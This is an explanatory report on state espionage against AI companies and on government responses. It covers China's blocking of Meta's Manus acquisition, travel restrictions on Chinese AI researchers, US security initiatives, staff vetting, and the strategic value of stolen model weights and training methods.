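DCSA counted 7% more foreign attempts to get American technology in 2025, even though reports of suspicious contacts fell sharply. Employees may have reported fewer harmless messages, or spies may have replaced crude mass emails, which are easy to spot, with fewer but better approaches. DCSA's analysts may also have become quicker to classify a contact as a real attempt. The totals can't show which of these happened, and a minor change in how analysts work could explain a rise as small as 7%.

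The figures are even less useful for estimating a rate at AI companies. They cover organizations from shipbuilders to university physics departments, and the totals don't show how many incidents involved AI. Some AI developers do classified work and may be in the figures, but a start-up with no security clearance has no duty to report to DCSA, so suspicious job offers to its engineers may not be counted.

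Even with a separate figure for AI companies, estimating the risk to each employee would require knowing how many people those companies employed. If 100 of the incidents had involved AI companies, the risk would be much higher among 5,000 staff than among 200,000. The estimate would also depend on whether DCSA counted an email to 50 engineers as one incident or 50. No count includes successful approaches that the target never found suspicious.

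Proofpoint's count has a similar limitation. It found fewer than ten recipients, but it sees only part of the world's email and was describing one group. The real total could be larger, though a careful attacker has good reason to keep such a campaign small, because each additional recipient might check with the supposed sender.

The public record shows that some approaches to staff are real and that serious people inside the companies think the problem is growing, but not that a typical AI researcher should expect to be approached. The risk is probably much higher for a few people, such as executives and engineers who work on unpublished training methods, than for the thousands who maintain ordinary products, so an average rate would mislead both groups.

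Each AI company could publish how many suspicious contacts its staff reported each year, how many of those its security team thought were probably state-linked, and how many people it employed. These figures wouldn't reveal anything sensitive. Google presumably has most of them already, since a member of its security team estimated how fast one kind of incident was increasing.

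## China's limits on its own AI researchers and on foreign buyers

China's government also worries about losing technology and people to foreigners. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought four months earlier for more than $2 billion. By then the government had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. Manus's founders had built the company in China and moved it to Singapore only about five months before the sale.

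### An American investor and an American rule

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several AI models in one place, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out whole tasks, such as researching a market or booking tickets. Manus relies on language models that other companies trained. Butterfly Effect wrote the software that directs those models through a task, so its most valuable asset was probably the team that knew how to write that software.

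That spring the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark about the deal. Since January 2025 the Treasury has run a programme that restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Lawyers often call it "reverse CFIUS" because it covers American investment going abroad.

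For AI, the rule depends on what a Chinese company's system is for and how much computing went into training it:

- Americans may not invest if the company develops AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- They may invest, but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing, if the company trains a model with more than 10²³ calculations or develops AI for certain other sensitive uses.
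- Investments in other AI companies are unrestricted.

OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so almost any Chinese company that trains its own large models now passes the lower threshold. Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that Manus was exempt because it built on existing models. Their conclusion is plausible, and the Treasury is not known to have taken action against Benchmark.

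In July 2025 Butterfly Effect moved to Singapore, closing its Chinese offices and laying off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reported that the move let the company bypass the American restrictions. Moving may not have been enough, because the restrictions also cover companies registered elsewhere if Chinese citizens or companies hold at least half of the shares or votes, and Manus had Chinese founders and several Chinese backers. But being based in Singapore could still reassure American investors and customers.

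Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and the Treasury proposed a further rule in October 2026, so founders have little reason to expect the American restrictions to disappear.

### The sale and the review

Meta announced its purchase of Manus at the end of December 2025. It said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Meta may have promised to end Chinese ownership partly because the American rule exempts buyouts that do so. To officials in Beijing, though, ending Chinese ownership meant that a successful Chinese team would belong entirely to an American company.

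On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess the deal. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China during the review, the Financial Times reported on 25 March. They could still travel inside the country, according to Kaur's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026).

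The newspaper had three sources for the meeting but only two for the travel ban, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), but he did not deny it. Meta said the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

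On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) described the announcement as a single line that did not name Meta. The announcement gave no detailed reasons.

By then Meta had paid for Manus and absorbed its staff. At the beginning of June, Meta cut those staff off from its internal data systems. On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had generated since the acquisition on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that the founders had taken back control by early September.

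The travel ban on the two founders apparently lasted until at least mid-August. On 17 August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, said Beijing planned to lift it now that the sale was off. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported on 8 October that Xiao was free to leave. These later reports support the original report of a ban. Their sequence also suggests that the ban was partly meant to get the sale reversed, though the authorities have not said so.

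### Who gained from the reversal

In July the Financial Times reported that earlier investors, including Tencent and ZhenFund, were discussing buying back Butterfly Effect at the $2 billion valuation Meta had paid. According to *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026), Benchmark would not take part. Manus's annualized sales had risen from $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million, so the buyers would pay four or five times annual sales, compared with the 20 times Meta had paid.

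On 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. IDG Capital and another investment firm, Boyu Capital, led the round, as AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported. Bloomberg had put the expected valuation at $4 billion. If the buyback went ahead at the reported price, the Chinese investors doubled their money on paper within months, while Meta got nothing for the growth. (One of the newspaper's sources doubted that Manus could keep growing so fast without Meta.)

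The founders did better than they might have feared in March. They have their company back, at about twice the value Meta put on it, and it still operates from Singapore. But in June the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. The listing process will not begin before 2027.

### Reviewing foreign buyers

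China blocked the sale under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign AI acquisition under the measures. Zhou compares the review system to CFIUS.

A foreign investor must file for a security review before taking control of a business in a field such as key technologies or important internet services. An investor with less than half of the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to undo a completed deal. The decision is final under China's Foreign Investment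 Law.

The Measures apply to direct and indirect investments in China, so the hardest legal question was why they covered Manus, a company in Singapore. Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look past where a company is registered to where its technology, data and people came from. On this view, Manus remained Chinese because engineers in China had developed most of its core technology. Zhou also suspects that officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. These are a lawyer's inferences, since the NDRC did not explain its decision.

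This approach has no obvious limit. A company that has spent ten years in Singapore and replaced its original software would presumably no longer count as Chinese, but nobody outside the government knows whether two years would be enough. Beijing also had leverage regardless of the law, because two of the founders were in China and reportedly could not leave, several backers were Chinese, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

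Officials have applied similar pressure to smaller investments. Around the time of the Manus decision, they told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to accept American investment without prior clearance, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg. ByteDance reportedly faces comparable limits.

### Controlling exports of technology

China can also require a company to get a licence before sending certain technologies abroad, even if no foreign buyer is involved. It added some AI methods to its list of restricted technologies in 2020, while the American government was trying to force a sale of TikTok. Zhou thinks parts of Manus's software may have needed approval before being transferred to Meta.

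On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would bring 23 AI-related technologies under export control, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. If these controls had applied in 2025, Butterfly Effect would probably have needed a licence to take its own code to Singapore.

The draft is less severe than the list suggests. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. According to the account, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without an export licence, and developers who release models openly would get licences automatically. It says the government mainly wants to oversee transfers of the underlying technology and its installation on servers abroad.

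### Keeping people in the country

New State Council rules on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Officials can now stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

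A 2012 law already lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if that might harm national security or interests, and it may have been the basis for keeping Xiao and Ji in China. The new rules explicitly connect exit bans to technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China used its wide powers only from actual cases.

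Press reports describe a broader system in which leading researchers need permission to travel even though nobody accuses them of breaking a rule. The table lists these reports alongside the published rules.

| Date | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials advised AI founders and researchers to avoid trips to the United States | The Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
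| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company held some employees' passports | The Information, unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Two of Manus's three founders could not leave China | Financial Times, two unnamed sources; later reports of the ban's end |
| May 2026 | Some leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms needed approval to go abroad | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-trade rules | Published State Council rules |
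| 28 September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

The February 2025 advice did not ban travel, but according to The Wall Street Journal, those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, and that the United States might have an executive arrested to gain leverage in negotiations. Many in China believe this happened to Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada detained in 2018 at the US government's request.

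The claim about passports has the weakest support, because it comes from one outlet and concerns one employer. It is believable, since Chinese state bodies have long collected passports from officials and some other staff, but one case doesn't show that private AI companies generally do the same. China's passport law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so it would matter whether the employees had agreed and whether officials had asked the company to collect the passports.

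The evidence for travel approvals is stronger. Bloomberg reported them twice, four months apart, and its second report added detail. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists to get approval for relatives' trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026) stresses that Bloomberg did not describe a general ban, and that it was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of all restricted employees. The sources expected the list of names to grow.

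No named official has confirmed the approvals in these accounts, and their legal basis is uncertain. The September rules, as Newtalk describes them, apply to people who have broken the law, so they don't cover an engineer going on holiday to Japan. Officials may be relying on the state secrets law, which requires people with access to such secrets to get approval before going abroad, or on companies' reluctance to refuse their requests.

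### Beijing's case

The State Council said the exit rules were meant to "safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Development is as important here as security. American export controls deny Chinese companies the best chips, so China's leaders see skilled engineers and original software as advantages they must not lose. State media say export control is meant to set clear boundaries and prevent misuse, not to stop exports.

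Chinese officials can also point out that Washington imposes similar limits. CFIUS can make a Chinese buyer sell an American company years after the purchase, and the Treasury restricts which Chinese AI companies Americans may fund. It is hard to see why China may not keep its technology from American buyers if the United States may do the same to Chinese buyers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears others may use "security" to restrict its technological development (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*).

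That argument is good when applied to companies but weaker when applied to people. The United States restricts foreign travel by some people with security clearances, who accepted the conditions when they took the work. It doesn't require ordinary OpenAI engineers or their children to ask permission before going abroad. An engineer who joined DeepSeek in 2024 had no reason to expect such a condition. Restricting relatives is also harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because a spouse usually knows nothing about training methods. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026) reports speculation that officials want to prevent whole families from leaving for good.

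### What it means for founders and researchers

A founder in China now has to satisfy two governments that want nearly opposite things.

| What the founder wants to do | American restrictions | Chinese restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Take American money to train a large model | The investor must notify the Treasury, or may not invest at all | Some leading companies reportedly need clearance first |
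| Move the company to Singapore | The investment rule still applies if Chinese owners hold half of it | The draft export controls would require a licence for listed technology |
| Sell the whole company to an American buyer | The investment rule permits it if no Chinese ownership remains | Officials can prohibit the sale, even after a move abroad |
| Meet investors in California | The founder needs a visa | Some leading figures reportedly need permission to leave |

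Founders will probably have fewer foreign buyers to choose from. An American company that buys a start-up like Manus risks having to undo the deal after paying and merging the teams, so it may offer less or look elsewhere. But Manus's fundraising shows that Chinese investors can replace at least some of the lost American money when a company is growing fast. A less successful start-up might have found nobody to buy it back.

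Researchers who need approval to travel may skip conferences abroad, especially when a late decision would waste the money spent on the trip. They can still publish, and their methods will spread through open models. But they miss the informal conversations in which people discuss failed experiments and look for collaborators, and foreign researchers miss the chance to learn from them. Chinese officials worried about leaks presumably require approval partly to reduce such conversations.

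Bloomberg suggested that the restrictions could make ambitious specialists choose early on between China and a career abroad. The restrictions do give them a reason to leave early. A new graduate has no company secrets, is not on any list and can usually leave. Once she has led a team at DeepSeek, she may need permission, and if she founds a company in China, Beijing may still treat it as Chinese after she moves it abroad. Rules meant to keep experienced people could therefore lead some of the most promising researchers to leave at the start of their careers.

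The restrictions may also make it harder for Chinese employers to recruit from abroad. A Chinese engineer in California who is considering a senior job in Hangzhou can compare the salaries more easily than they can judge the risk that, a year into the job, they will need official approval to visit friends in California.

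## American plans to protect AI companies from foreign states

The American government has mostly left AI companies to guard their own secrets, whereas the Chinese government can stop a leading AI engineer from going abroad. Since 2024, several people with contacts inside the AI companies have argued that the companies do this badly.

### The case for much tighter security

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had worked at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

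Aschenbrenner thought companies might build AI that could do AI research by itself within three or four years, and that whoever led then would soon have a decisive military advantage. A spy could easily take that lead away, because a model's weights are stored in a file and people can explain a training method in conversation. He considered protecting the methods more urgent than protecting the weights. Stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not have helped China much, but researchers were already developing the methods for building its far more capable successors. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026.

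Much of Aschenbrenner's evidence concerned what state hackers had done elsewhere, such as stealing 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. For the AI companies themselves, he cited Linwei Ding's arrest and Google DeepMind's scale for the protection of model weights, which ran from 0 to 4. He said DeepMind admitted to being at 0. That admission is good evidence of weak protection, since a company has no reason to exaggerate its own failings, but it does not show that anyone had stolen anything.

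He thought companies could quickly match the security of secretive trading firms, whose employees could give away a profitable strategy in an hour but rarely do, but that protecting later systems would require the government's help. He wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and staff who accepted security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He answered the objection that these measures would slow research by arguing that American companies would still be better off working at 90% of their speed than having China steal every result. That argument holds only if China would otherwise steal nearly all of their results.

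Harris and Harris (2025), two brothers who run the advisory firm Gladstone AI, concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI company. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former government hackers and special forces veterans. They also worried about Chinese-made parts in data centres and about relying on Taiwan for nearly all chips.

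The Harrises' most alarming claim came from insiders, who said foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The Harrises did not name the models or the states. One researcher repeated a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies saw everything it did. The joke shows what staff believed, and they may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether they knew this or only suspected it.

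The brothers described how a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) might work, with its own secure data centre and intelligence operations to disrupt rival projects. They also called insiders a big problem because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and Beijing can pressure people with relatives or money in China. The possibility of coercion is not evidence against any particular researcher.

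### How the predictions have held up

The companies have improved their security since then, as Harris and Harris already acknowledged in 2025. In May that year Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. The companies have also hired counterintelligence staff, and OpenAI now searches its meeting rooms for microphones. These measures roughly match the trading-firm standard. No company is known to make its whole research staff work under the conditions Aschenbrenner wanted for later systems.

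His deadline passed in June 2026 without any public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights or a major training breakthrough. Ding's files were mostly about chips and data centres. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such theft happened, because a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it.

Aschenbrenner thought China might get stuck without American secrets about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model trained this way in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published a description of its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the answers of OpenAI's models, but anyone with an account can collect those answers. Secrecy seems to have given OpenAI a lead of about four months in this case.

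### Prosecuting thieves

In February 2023, under President Joe Biden, the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop rival states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. The Commerce Department said the strike force would work in more than ten cities. Prosecutors and export-control investigators built cases together, some about stolen secrets and others about restricted goods shipped abroad. In the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco promised "real-time intelligence and 21st century data analytics".

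The first cases came that May, as Lynch, Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US Justice Dept to announce ‘disruptive technology’ task force cases*. In one, prosecutors accused a former Apple engineer, who had already flown to China, of taking code for self-driving cars. By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 criminal cases, according to IANS, including Ding's.

Six people told The New York Times that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. Prosecutions have continued without the strike force, including the case over the recorder at OpenAI. Disbanding it probably weakened coordination, since different departments may investigate a smuggled chip and a stolen chip design that go to the same buyer.

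Even a busy strike force mostly acts after secrets have been stolen. Tom Lyons of The 2430 Group, which studies foreign economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that prosecutors punish individuals but leave the system behind them "untouched". He was speaking about several industries, including solar power and telecoms (Lyons, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also wants the government to concentrate on preventing theft. It warned that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had shifted their priorities and become worse at detecting Chinese theft just as Beijing was stepping it up (ITIF, 2025).

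### NSPM-11 and the November task force

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly. One paragraph covers protecting AI companies and gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with them.

Besides threat intelligence and help with vetting staff, the White House text lists:

- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses;
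- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and computer security at data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

All of this is optional for the companies and depends on Congress providing the money. The memorandum also mentions "malicious distillation", which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model without permission.

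To help with vetting, officials might advise a company on what to ask applicants, or they might check names against intelligence files that the company cannot see. Checking names would catch more spies, but an applicant could be rejected because of a record they are not allowed to see. The memorandum does not specify which kind of help officials would give, though a classified annex or later guidance may.

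NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024 that had already told agencies to share counterintelligence information with AI developers. Six weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people were moved from watching Chinese spies to counterterrorism. Another witness, Seth Jones, said that federal agencies had received extra duties to protect quantum technology but that AI had no comparable system, as the Russian technology site SecurityLab reported in *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (2026).

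The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. (Trump had told federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence".) Its stated purpose differs from the strike force's. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which follows the department's announcement, lists the targets as foreign states, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI. The announcement also mentions safeguarding critical technologies, but does not name theft from AI companies as a target.

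The Justice Department's AI task force also takes over the unit that sues American states over their AI laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). The department did not say how many people the task force will have or what it will cost. The task force will be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which works with six frontier developers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads that body and may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

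Aschenbrenner pointed out that a company that accepts slower research for the sake of security may lose ground to one that doesn't. Common standards would help with this problem, but companies that write their own standards have a reason to write easy ones. Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) argue in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* that Congress should investigate companies at risk of espionage and push them to improve their defences.

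### What the NSA and the CIA are doing

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, said on 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people. It said it was working with the companies to counter that threat and denied reports that it was slowing them down, according to Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The statement doesn't identify the companies or describe the work.

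The same day, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with American companies. A current and a former official named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, though the newspaper could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. Stan (2026) writes in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are after.

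Telling a company what spies want from it is ordinary counterintelligence, but telling it where its competitors are struggling may also help it decide what to work on. The Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), noted that the briefings appear to break a long-standing rule against giving American companies foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. Whether they do depends on how specific the information is. The results of a failed training run at DeepSeek would be a trade secret, for example, while the fact that China is short of chips is hardly one.

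President Barack Obama put the rule against spying to help American companies in writing in 2014 and tried to get China to adopt something similar. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the reasons for this rule no longer hold, because national security now depends heavily on private companies and the US no longer has so much more to lose than to gain from commercial spying. But one of the original objections still applies, which is that secretly helping a few companies distorts competition. For example, a start-up competing with OpenAI would presumably not receive the same briefings.

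China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said American agencies had "stolen trade secrets from other countries" and treated competition as a security issue. American officials have long answered such accusations by saying that they spy for security, while China spies to help its companies, but that answer is now harder to give if the report is right.

### Vetting, need-to-know access and separated work

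As computer defences have improved, spies have turned more to recruiting people, according to a 2025 paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American trade association. Companies can respond by checking their staff, limiting what each person can see and separating the most sensitive work from the rest.

Suppose a Californian AI company has 1,000 researchers, 450 of them born abroad, and wants to protect a new training method. The company cannot just keep foreign-born researchers away from the method. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with narrow exceptions, and the company would lose some of the people who invented the method. Requiring government security clearances would have a similar effect, because clearances normally go only to American citizens.

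The company can vet everyone for the same things, such as false claims about past jobs, undisclosed employers, a stake in a competitor or unexplained payments. Imagine that five of the 1,000 researchers are secretly working for a foreign state. Vetting finds three of them but also raises a false alarm about 5% of the others, or about 50 people. Only one in 18 of the people it flags is then a spy. (The numbers are invented, and five spies is probably too many, which would make the real ratio worse.)

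Vetting works better if the company first limits who has access to its secrets. If only 40 people need the details of the method, the same checks produce about two false alarms, and the security team can investigate each one properly. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024) recommends screening people before they are hired and assessing risk based on their role. Under this approach, a Canadian working on the secret method gets more scrutiny than a Chinese colleague who maintains the company's website.

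The same document describes a man who promoted himself to the Chinese government while working for an American company. He later resigned and bought a one-way ticket to China, and officers caught him at the airport with the company's algorithm. The company could not have discovered any of this when it hired him. Ding also worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. A company would therefore have to repeat the checks, especially when someone moves to more sensitive work.

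Under need-to-know access, the 40 people can open the full description of the method, but the other 960 cannot. Separation goes further by dividing the work between groups, so that a spy in one group would learn only part of the method. One group might work on the training data and another on scoring answers, each on computers that cannot send files outside. Anyone copying the weights would need a second person's approval.

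| | A hidden foreign investor | An employee whom a state has recruited | A careless employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | No effect, unless the company also checks who is behind the investor's money | May reveal a second job or strange payments, but misses a recent approach | Almost no effect |
| Need-to-know access | Keeps methods out of investor briefings, if the company applies it to the board as well | Limits the loss to what that person's work requires | Limits what the person can let slip at a party |
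| Separated work | Protects files, but not what executives choose to tell | Makes copying slow and visible, but cannot stop the person from remembering | Stops most accidental uploads and lost laptops |

Tighter access limits might have kept some of Google's TPU documents from Ding, who worked on GPUs, but they would not have stopped him from describing his own work to investors.

These measures have drawbacks. A researcher who cannot see another group's failed experiments may spend two months repeating one. A mistake that someone outside the 40 might have spotted could ruin a training run. New employees also learn less, which makes the company a worse place to start a career. It therefore makes sense to restrict access to the weights and a few methods, and to leave most research open within the company.

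### What stolen weights and methods are worth

All these plans assume that theft would let a rival nearly catch up with the American companies. How much theft would help depends on what the rival steals, how many chips it has and how far behind it already is.

If a model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. Ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each could store them, and perhaps 16 could run the model. China has many times that number, so a shortage of chips would not stop it from running a stolen model, but it would limit the number of copies. A few hundred copies might be enough for a hacking unit, while a company serving a hundred million customers would need far more chips.

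The same limit applies to the theft Aschenbrenner feared most, the theft of a model that can do AI research. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the model as researchers, and would have a tenth of the computing power for their experiments. The stolen model could still greatly speed up a country's research, but the victim would have the same model and more chips to run it on.

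Methods work differently because they make every later training run cheaper. Put simply:

effective computing = chips × efficiency of the methods

Loosening export controls on chips makes stolen methods more valuable, because a company with more chips gains more from them. Suppose an American company has 10 units of chips and an efficiency of 4, while a Chinese company has 1 unit and an efficiency of 2. Multiplying chips by efficiency puts the American company ahead by 40 to 2. If the Chinese company steals all the methods, the lead narrows to 40 to 4, but the American company still has ten times as many chips. If the Chinese company had as many chips, the same theft would bring it level. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told the July hearing that chips remained a serious American advantage and criticised the relaxation of export controls, according to SecurityLab.

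The size of the American lead matters just as much. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

The value of stealing secret methods depends on how far ahead they are. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods would be equivalent to having ten times as many chips (10^(0.5 × 2) = 10). A three-month lead would be equivalent to having only about a third more (10^(0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 1.33), which would be useful but hardly decisive.

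This may understate the value for several reasons. The companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer than three months. Such comparisons usually rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of a model trained on a competitor's answers. Methods may also be improving faster now than in 2024. And the gap may be small partly because secrets have already leaked, in which case better security would widen it.

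Still, a state can mostly catch up without spying. Any government, including Russia's or Iran's, can download an open model, so stealing an American model gains it only what that model can do beyond the open one. Distillation requires only accounts with an American company, so vetting staff does not prevent it. The strongest reason to protect weights is probably that a future model may be much more useful or dangerous than anything a state can download. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that a thief can remove a model's safeguards.

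### Does thinking of AI as a race make it more dangerous?

Some researchers object to the thinking behind these plans. If American leaders believe that China will win unless they hurry, they will be tempted to skip safety tests. Chinese leaders will see this and hurry too, and each side's haste will confirm the other's fears. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talk of a race can be harmful because it makes cooperation on safety harder.

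Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled part of the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can knowing more about other teams' progress, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to take risks. The model is very simple, but by its logic the CIA's briefings might make an accident more likely, and better secrecy might make one less likely.

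Aschenbrenner replies that weak security leads to the closest race. A country with a lead of one or two years has time to slow down and test a dangerous system, but a country with a lead of one or two months does not. He thinks the risk of self-destruction is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, and that theft would bring them level. His argument is persuasive if the leader would use the time for safety, which he largely assumes, but it is less persuasive when the lead in released models is already about three months.

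He compares this with early fission research. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results secret from the Nazis. At one early meeting Niels Bohr objected that secrecy had no place in physics. Szilard's caution was justified in at least one case, because German physicists wrongly rejected graphite for reactors while Enrico Fermi's measurements showing that it could work remained unpublished. But Germany never came close to a bomb, and the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, continued after Germany surrendered.

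People who want an agreement with China also have reason to want better security, because two governments could hardly agree to limit a dangerous model if a third could steal it and run it without limits. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations calls for both security work and dialogue with China, according to Daws.

The objection applies much more strongly to some plans than to others. Harris and Harris's proposal to disrupt rival projects gives China a new reason to hurry, because Chinese officials would have to assume that their own laboratories were the target. Anthropic's limit on how fast its weights can leave a data centre gives China no such reason.

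## The China Initiative and the cost of suspicion

A false alarm raised by the FBI can do far more harm than one inside a company, which may lead only to a few uncomfortable interviews. Several professors lost their jobs and laboratories this way under the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The best-known cases had nothing to do with AI, but computer scientists were among the researchers most afraid of the programme.

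### From stolen secrets to missing disclosures

The Justice Department set up the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, and some cases fitted that aim well. In November 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal secrets from American aviation companies. But prosecutors also began charging academics who had not told American funding agencies about posts or money in China. These became known as research integrity cases.

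The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to count the cases themselves. In the fullest count, published in MIT Technology Review in December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 were about research integrity, a category that grew from no cases in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. By December 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of all defendants, though many of the others were abroad, beyond the reach of US authorities.

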